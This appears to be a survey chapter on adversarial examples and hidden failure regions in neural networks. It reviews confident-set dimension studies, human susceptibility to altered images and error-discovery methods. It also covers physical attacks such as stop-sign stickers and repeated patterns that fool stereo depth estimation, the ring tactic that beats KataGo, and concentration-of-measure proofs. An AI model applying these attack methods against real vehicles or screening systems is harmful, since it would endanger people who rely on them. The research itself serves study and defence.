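Fooling images prove that these regions exist but not how far they extend. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure them. For a class c, they collect every image that the network assigns to c with a probability above 0.9:

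{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. They call this set the network's "perceptual manifold" for the class, and "confident set" will do as a plainer name. Nobody can list its members, so they drew samples from it:

1. Draw an image of pure noise, with every value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image a little in the direction that most raises the logarithm of p(c | x).
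3. Move any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p(c | x) passes 0.9, then stop and keep the image.

With up to a million samples per class, they asked how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples are uncorrelated between any two of them:

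PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three equal variances give 3, and a set that varies in only one direction gives 1. The ratio counts directions but gives less weight to those in which the samples hardly vary.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for the dataset's photographs of a single class. A second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, which become more nearly equal as the dimension rises. It gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

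The gap was wider for larger images. A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs, although the threshold for this network was 0.8 because sampling takes a lot of computation. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP has no fixed classes, so they required a similarity score of at least 0.6 between an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The participation ratio was above 135,000, and the samples looked like static. The nonsense phrase "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave the same result, within statistical error.

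They concluded that networks and people are "exponentially misaligned". A cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of 2 to the power d in d dimensions, so a set with 3,060 dimensions could contain vastly more images than one with 20. If a network's "cat" set nearly fills image space, any picture of a dog must lie close to it, and a small change to the picture will make the network classify the dog as a cat.

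If this explanation is right, robust networks should have confident sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them made robust by training on adversarial examples made against them (adversarial training). The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 in the most robust networks, which is still about 25 times the figure for photographs. The ImageNet networks followed the same trend.

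Classes also differed within a single network. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from each looked like the right animal. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016, and no class produced recognisable samples.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with nearness, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a simplified case. They replaced the confident set with a solid ellipsoid that has d dimensions and a random centre, and calculated its expected squared distance from a random image:

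E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The formula has two parts because the ellipsoid extends in only d of the D dimensions. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each of the other D − d dimensions adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's d dimensions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond R counts.

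The table shows the formula's results for CIFAR-10 images. A radius of 19.3 corresponds to the simulated ellipsoids, whose radii ranged from 6 to 30.

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid (d) | Root-mean-square radius (R) | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.3 | 509 |
| 1,500 | 19.3 | 262 |
| 3,072 | 19.3 | 11 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 468 |

At a fixed radius of 19.3, the distance falls steadily as the dimension rises. For the full-dimensional case, the simulation gave about 50, but the formula gives 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Even 11 is well outside the usual attack budget, since changing every number in the image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The model therefore explains why a large, high-dimensional set is closer than a random image would be, but not why it is as close as adversarial examples are.

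The last row of the table shows that nearness depends on size as well as dimension. An ellipsoid with a radius of 1 in 3,072 dimensions is almost as far away as a large one in 20 dimensions.

### Does a high participation ratio mean a large set?

The participation ratio does not measure size. Multiplying every variance by the same number leaves it unchanged, so a tiny ball and a huge one have the same ratio. The argument from cubes also works in reverse, since the volume of a cube with sides of length ½ shrinks exponentially with dimension.

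A network's probabilities add up to 1, so no image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once. The ten confident sets for CIFAR-10 therefore don't overlap, and on average each can fill at most a tenth of image space, even though a standard network's sets have participation ratios near 3,060. A set can still pass close to every image while filling little of the space, as thin layers spread throughout it would.

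A more serious problem is that every sample starts as noise. A million images of untouched noise would have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/1,000,000), which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. These values are very close to the figures for the standard networks. The search stops as soon as the confidence passes the threshold, which in a standard network takes only a small change, so the samples are still nearly noise and have nearly the same participation ratio. The CLIP result for a meaningless phrase is equally consistent with this explanation and with the idea that CLIP scores static as a match for anything.

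The figure for standard networks is still striking, because it shows that almost any patch of static lies close to one patch that the network confidently classifies as a cat and another that it confidently classifies as a truck. But this finding is about distance, and the number of dimensions adds little to it. The short distances also weaken another of the tests. Salvatore and colleagues predicted that confident sets of lower dimension would lie further from random images, and found squared distances ranging from near zero in standard networks to about 600. Samples that hardly move will have both a short distance and a high participation ratio, so the two measures would tend to go together even if the explanation were wrong.

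They also repeated the search for the "truck" class from natural images instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise, so the closeness isn't specific to noise. This check compared distances but not dimensions, so it doesn't show what the participation ratio would be if the search didn't start from noise. The participation ratios for CIFAR-10 levelled off before a million samples, so a larger sample wouldn't change them much.

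The figures for robust networks are harder to attribute to the starting noise, because those searches moved far from it and the samples lost much of their resemblance to static. A low ratio could mean that the set is narrow, or that the search keeps finding similar patterns in a wide set. The 0.9 threshold also excludes many real photographs for these networks, which typically give 60% to 70% confidence to test photographs that they classify correctly. CLIP's set has the same problem, since a photograph of a cat scores only about 0.3 for "an image of a cat".

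The comparison with people is also indirect, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe the photographs in a dataset, not all the images that people would confidently call a cat. People still recognise a cat when every pixel has changed a little, so the set of images they recognise as cats extends some distance in all 3,072 directions.

The link between dimension and robustness is a correlation across networks that differ in many ways. Nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional confident sets, which would be a more direct test. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* argues instead that standard training learns very slowly from subtle features that vary little between images, and leaves the network fragile to changes in those features if it stops too soon. If that is right, longer or different training could make a network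 robust and also shrink its confident sets, without one causing the other.

### Can people guess the network's label?

Nguyen and colleagues described their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested that claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, which reports eight online experiments, most with about 200 people. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. Participants had no time limit.

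In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 of the patterned fooling images one at a time and asked them to choose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. When people could choose from all 48 labels, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images, against 10% by chance. The results were similar when the question was simply "What is this?"

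They also showed people eight images of static and asked which one best matched a label such as "robin", which was shown with five photographs of robins. For six of the eight labels, people most often chose the image that the network had given that label.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed the conclusion. They found agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob. In their own five experiments, they varied the images and the available labels. Agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for such clues, and people seldom chose the network's label when the alternatives also shared superficial features with the image.

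Zhou and Firestone tried to rule out simple guesses by asking people to choose between AlexNet's first and second labels for an image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People favoured the first label for 71% of the images. This suggests that they noticed more than colour in some images, but they were still choosing between two labels supplied by the network.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, because Zhou and Firestone doubted that people truly recognised most of the images. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. A standard classifier has to choose from its list of classes, and so did the people in these experiments. The results show that some fooling images contain real traces of the labelled object, but not that people would make the network's mistake if they could answer "none of these".

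### Alterations that also influence people

People can still see what a slightly altered photograph shows. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked whether the alteration affects them at all. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The attack changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see these changes, but the object was still visible.

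Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by bursts of random black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. An alteration might just make a picture harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the alteration alone turned upside down. This control has the same strength and texture, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright version did so on 57% to 89%.

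People made more mistakes with the upright alteration. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed the data and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, with an effect size of 0.66 standard deviations. In another condition, neither of the two answers was right. For example, people had to choose "cat" or "dog" for an image of an airplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the alteration pushed them towards that class as well as making the image less clear.

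The brief viewing time matters a great deal, because people with unlimited time usually gave the original class. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, 50 people misclassified 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accepted that part of the original effect might come from the alteration hiding important details.

Their new experiments therefore used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps, and let people look as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment with 389 people, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants judged which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. Neither version looked like a cat or a truck, so participants could not base their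 answers on anything obvious in the photograph.

With changes of 2 steps, 52% of people's choices matched the attack's prediction, compared with 50% by chance. For a network not used to make the alterations, the figure was 85.3%. The bias in people averaged 5 to 7 percentage points across all sizes of change, grew with the size, and appeared for every pair of classes tested. When people classified single images, they made few errors even at 16 steps. The experiments show that people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but not that these patterns change what people see in a picture.

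Attacks on a robust network can have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed images for 200 milliseconds to 119 people recruited online, who chose among nine animal categories. They allowed changes to each image of up to 30 in L2 norm. A change of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs and, if spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 20 steps. Random changes of this size don't stop people recognising the animal.

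Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes made with a standard network had almost no effect on people's answers, whereas after changes made with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target category, while staying within the same distance of the original image, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers.

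They also started from pure noise, and people chose the intended category for the resulting images 70% of the time, although the images for some categories were unconvincing. Salvatore and colleagues also found recognisable animals when they searched from noise with their most robust networks. Adversarial training seems to make a network rely more on features that people use. People still needed changes about twice as large as the network did for the same disruption, so the match is only partial.

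### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people gave the original image. They assumed that the alteration was too small to change the true class, and people with unlimited time mostly still gave the original label, which supports this assumption. They warned that research on fooling people without a time limit would need a better standard than human labels, because the attack would change those labels.

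Gaziv and colleagues' images raise this problem. If a picture began as a dog and most people now call it a crab, a network that answers "crab" agrees with them. The network is wrong under the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label, but may be right under the error-region definition, which uses the correct label for the altered image. The images' distance of 30 is ten times the budget used to train the network, so one could say that the change is too large for the original label to apply.

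Under the standard CIFAR-10 budget, which lets an attack change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the changes can sometimes alter what people see in an image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and showed people the altered images that fooled it. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to them. From this small study, the researchers estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full attacked test set, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer fitted its original label. They forecast that the robust accuracy of ever larger networks will level off near the same figure.

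If the estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 percentage points counted as the network's errors come from altered images whose original labels are no longer correct. A network that scored 100% would then disagree with people on about a tenth of the test set. The problem grows as networks improve, because images that fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed restricting attacks to images that still fit their original label, which would require a way to check the label of each altered image.

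People don't always agree on an image's label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes images made to lie on the boundary between two of a network's classes, and people disagreed about how to label them. A majority vote can supply a label for scoring the network on such an image, but if the network gives the minority's answer, not everyone would call that a mistake.

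## Errors on ordinary inputs and in deployed systems

To produce the errors described so far, someone had to alter a photograph or build an image from noise. Failure regions can also contain unaltered inputs, such as a phone snapshot or a web page, and users then run into the errors by accident. These errors are hardest to notice when the network's confidence is high, because reviewers usually check only low-confidence outputs.

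### Confident errors that sampling misses

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that its clients' advertisements don't appear beside it. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages that contain it and 95% of those that don't. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 would contain hate speech, and the classifier would miss about one of them. A reviewer checking pages at random would therefore have to read about 20,000 to find one miss, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

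Reviewers can save time by reading only the pages on which the classifier has low confidence. Attenberg and colleagues call the errors among these pages "known unknowns". Reviewers who do this will miss the "unknown unknowns", which are errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

To find these errors, Attenberg and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that would fool the classifier. The payment for a successful page rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents. Separate reviewers decided what each page contained. In an early version, most people submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as offensive, because these were easier to find. The researchers then set up a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless.

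For the hate-speech classifier, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. The figures for an adult-content classifier were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors people found, the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence. These percentages measure how well people can find errors, not how often a classifier errs on ordinary pages.

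### Searching a pool of unlabelled inputs

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of which inputs a person should check. Their method needs only the model's labels and confidence scores, and it assumes that confident errors cluster. For example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats may learn to go by colour, and then confidently label every white dog a cat. The search works as follows:

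1. Collect the inputs that the model assigned to one class, such as "cat", with a confidence above some threshold (0.65 in the experiments).
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, each with a short description.
3. Ask a person for the correct label of one random input from each group.
4. Score each group by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for groups with few labels. The reward is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the person's time.
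5. Ask for the label of another input from the group with the highest score, update the scores, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

In its basic form the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of labels from the group and T is the total from all groups. Suppose a person has labelled 40 images, and ignore the charge for labelling:

| Group | Labels so far | Errors found | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
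|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.66 |
| White cats | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Brown dogs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

The search next picks a brown dog. That group has produced no errors yet, but two labels are too few to judge it. If more brown dogs are labelled and none reveals an error, the group's bonus shrinks and the search returns to white dogs. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give a group's older results less weight as its unlabelled images run out.

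Researchers tested the method on photographs of cats and dogs, using a model trained only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black. The search chose white chihuahuas and brown dogs more often than white cats. It also came closer to the best possible sequence of choices than random checking, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the images least like the training data. The researchers created the gap in the training data themselves. The main results are for decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of simple tests. The method can't find a kind of error that is missing from the pool of inputs it searches.

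### Groups of errors with a common cause

A list of individual errors doesn't show a developer what the errors have in common. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some rely on seeing a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, so they often miss the condition in patients who haven't been treated yet.

Domino looks for such groups automatically. It uses a model like CLIP to place images and phrases in a shared space, finds clusters of images on which the classifier makes similar errors, and describes each cluster with a matching phrase. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it in 1,235 settings where they knew which group the classifier handled badly. The group was rare in the training data, often mislabelled there, or affected by a misleading correlation like the one with chest drains. Domino found 36%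 of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest, so a developer who runs it and finds nothing can't conclude that the classifier has no such weakness.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used a simpler geometric method in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. For each class, they fitted a flat surface in CLIP's space to separate the images that a classifier got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to this surface runs from easy images to hard ones, and phrases far along it describe the hard ones. The classifier's own internal features can also help to predict errors, but they preferred CLIP because a classifier may have memorised its unusual training images.

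They applied this to a classifier that looks for effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in X-rays. Among images without effusion, the ones the method flagged as likely errors were mostly taken from the front of the patient. Hospitals usually take the clearer view from behind if the patient is well enough to stand. Front views made up 38% of the images without effusion but 55% of the classifier's errors on them. Given the overall error rate of 12.6%, the classifier was wrong on about 18% of front views and 9% of views from behind. It may therefore be treating the view as a sign of illness, which the average error rate would not show.

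### Photographs that fool many networks

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built a test set, ImageNet-A, from unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. It has 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website for sharing and identifying wildlife pictures. They discarded any photograph that either of two ResNet-50 classifiers labelled correctly in any of ten crops, or to which either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925 photographs. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand.

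A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, although ordinary classifiers score about 90% or more on standard images of the same classes. Estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 90%. Networks with other designs also did badly, including the vision transformer DeiT-base, which reached 28.2%. Many errors came from backgrounds and textures. Networks mistook hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds, associated snow with shovels, and labelled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

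Because the researchers kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, a score of 2% doesn't mean that a network fails on 98% of new photographs. The filtering does give a rough idea of how often such errors occur. Of the dragonfly photographs, 11% passed the strict first filter, though some of those may have been unclear or wrongly labelled by users.

Newer networks do much better. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), five large vision models scored between 69.3% and 87.3% on ImageNet-A without training on ImageNet's labels. Smaller and older networks still score low. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, by Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), networks with up to 304 million parameters averaged 27.13%. The researchers also generated new test images by adding unusual details to captions, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup, and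 keeping the images that were hardest for ResNet-50. Accuracy fell by about 45% across several datasets. An automatic object detector checked that the named object was still present, so people may not see it clearly in some images.

Scores near 87% on ImageNet-A may be close to the highest possible, because some of its labels are wrong. Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated that 10% are wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). Any search for images that networks get wrong also collects mislabelled images. Guo tested this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using labels that people had carefully redone. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised. A developer who counts every disagreement with a label as a network's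 error will therefore overestimate the network's failure regions.

### More data or larger models?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often changing a correctly classified image made a model misclassify it. The changes included colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, inserted objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic styles. None of them used gradients, so the results concern visible changes, not the misclassified input nearest to each original.

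Across the models, the average failure rate in per cent followed

failure rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the failure rate. Going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion, about 18,000 times as many, lowers the predicted failure rate only from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

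Larger models also tend to have more training data, so part of the apparent benefit of data may come from size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, tenfold more data was associated with a failure rate only 0.46 points lower, and a tenfold larger model with one 12.5 points lower. These figures are still correlations among models with different designs and training methods. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had a failure rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but didn't beat it.

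Changing the training method can improve accuracy even when the dataset stays the same. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, kept the data and the amount of computation fixed and added a final stage of training on larger versions of the images. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on ImageNet, but by an average of 1.4 points across six test sets, including ImageNet-A.

### Road signs and repeated patterns

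An attack on a camera in the street has to work from many distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed black and white stickers for a stop sign by optimising them over many views of the sign at once. Their research classifier, which worked on cropped pictures of signs, mistook the stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The test doesn't show how often a car would fail to stop, because a complete driving system also has to locate the sign, combines many frames and may use a map.

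Errors in judging distance can affect driving more directly. Many vehicles and robots use stereo vision, in which two cameras side by side photograph the same scene. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so software can work out the distance from the shift. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the usual calculation. For each point x in the left picture, the software looks for the shift d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d), which measures how much the two pictures differ there. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

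C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for any whole number n, and several shifts fit almost equally well. Suppose the distance in metres is 300 divided by the shift in pixels. An object 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 also fit, so the software may place it at 15 or 7.5 metres.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities found that simple visual patterns can trick several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a self-driving system judged part of the vehicle to be close enough to trigger automatic braking, though it was farther away. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that fences and other regularly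 spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker.

But repetition doesn't always cause an error. In a test in *DepthVanish*, a small patch with a plain repeated pattern had almost no effect. The software estimated its distance at 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the attack work, even against a commercial depth camera.

A wrong distance estimate matters most when the rest of a car's software acts on it. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a vehicle with a texture that made it blend into the background of the depth map, then placed it ahead of a simulated car running Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving platform. The car kept its speed and lane and hit the vehicle from behind.

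The Florida team tried to fix the cause of the ambiguity instead of training on more striped images. They changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go gives unusually clear evidence of hidden failure regions, because every position comes from legal moves and the rules decide who has won. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which normally plays far better than any person. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. It wins mainly by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounding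 the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Strong human players have learned this method and used it to win without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. KataGo's developers had created the first defence by adding hand-built examples of the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran repeated rounds of attack and retraining, a form of adversarial training. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer.

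| Program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on hand-built examples | 91% |
| KataGo after repeated attack and retraining | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against older attacks, but none withstood the new ones, most of which used variations of the same ring of stones. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness.

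### Attacks outside the laboratory

*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals mostly use simpler methods than researchers do. In one of its case studies, fraudsters got fake login pages past an image-based detector with tricks such as blurring or cropping company logos. These tricks still exploit errors in a classifier, but they need no access to its weights and little technical skill.

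MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, describes how two people in China passed a tax authority's face-recognition check by feeding it videos made from photographs they had bought, then issued fraudulent invoices worth about $77 million. An attacker who can succeed this way has little reason to compute the smallest change that would fool the network. The small number of known gradient attacks is therefore weak evidence that deployed networks would resist them.

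Collections of incidents can prove that a kind of attack has happened, but they can't show how common it is. Companies may keep attacks quiet, and researchers and journalists tend to report the most striking ones. To calculate a rate, someone would also need to know how many attempts failed and how many inputs the system handled correctly.

Many errors also go unnoticed. Attenberg and colleagues contrast hate-speech screening with credit-card fraud, where the bank eventually learns of the error because the customer complains about the charge. If a classifier passes a page of hate speech as harmless, the firm may never find out. A company can estimate how many such errors it misses only by having people check a random sample of the inputs its system accepted.

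## What can be proved about errors in high dimensions

A proof can cover every possible classifier, not only those that someone has tested with searches or random checks. Researchers have proved that, for some kinds of data, any classifier with more than a tiny error rate must have an error close to almost every input. It is much less clear whether photographs are data of that kind.

### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

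The proofs use a property of many high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. Take a sphere of radius 1 and mark its northern half. On an ordinary globe, the marked half and a strip reaching 0.1 south of the equator together cover 55% of the surface. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a lower limit for a sphere in n dimensions and a strip of width ε:

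share covered ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the marked half and the strip cover all but about one part in 7 million.

This happens because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given line, including the line through the poles. The poles can be placed anywhere, so however the sphere is cut in half, most of it lies close to the cut. The same limit holds for any other set that covers half the sphere. Of all such sets, a half-sphere has the least area within a given distance of it, so scattered patches with the same total area have more of the sphere close to them.

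### From a small error rate to errors near most inputs

A good classifier errs on far fewer than half of its inputs, so the argument needs another step. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, supplied one that works in any concentrated space. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. Suppose a classifier errs on a share e of inputs, and e is larger than α(b₁). The proof runs as follows:

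1. Call an input safe if it lies further than b₁ from every error, and suppose that at least half of all inputs are safe.
2. Then all but a share α(b₁) of inputs lie within b₁ of a safe input.
3. The errors make up a larger share than α(b₁), so at least one error lies within b₁ of a safe input. That contradicts the meaning of "safe", so more than half of all inputs must lie within b₁ of an error.
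4. Those inputs now form a set containing more than half of the total. Allowing a further distance b₂ therefore reaches all but a share α(b₂).

For inputs made of n independent numbers, distance can be measured by how many numbers the attacker changes. If a classifier errs on a share e of inputs, at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/e of all inputs are within b changes of an error. With an error rate of 1% and n = 3,072, changing 169 numbers (5.5% of them) is enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. With n = 150,528, the size of a standard ImageNet input, changing 1,178 numbers (0.8%) is enough. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an algorithm can find such errors in time polynomial in n.

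However, inputs made of independent numbers look like static, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. The theorem also uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial examples on a task with a known right answer. The task was to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point in 500 dimensions came from. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. A gradient search restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

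For any classifier with error rate e on the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues showed that the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million. They trained 60 networks with three designs and various amounts of data. Whenever errors were common enough to measure, the distances came close to this limit.

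However, a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly from an unlimited supply of training points. With only a million points, its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, yet 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 axes were too long or too short to fit between the spheres. The errors in different directions almost always cancelled out on random points, but an attacker could choose a direction in which they didn't.

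On MNIST, by contrast, concentration doesn't explain why a network's errors were so close to the images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digit images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network that erred on 0.7% of images had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Its error rate alone would have allowed the errors to be at least five times further away.

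### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used a more realistic model of images. They assumed that a generator turns a list z of d normally distributed random numbers into an image. The generator is smooth, so moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

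1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L this is 83%. Suppose d is 100, L is 1 and the images have the same average length as z, about 10. Then changing an image by a fifth of its length is enough to alter the label of most images, and the generator could have produced the altered image.

The model also predicts that adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. If no class is too large and two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of images, then for at least 73% of images, a single change of size 2L alters both classifiers' labels.

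Fawzi and colleagues then compared the limit with real networks, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100. The theorem implied that a quarter of the images would get a different label if altered by at most 10% of their length. For a standard network, the search found that 0.6% was enough when the altered image had to come from the generator, and 0.02% when it could be any image. The 0.02% figure is about 500 times smaller than the theorem's limit. Adversarial training reduced this gap to about 50 times.

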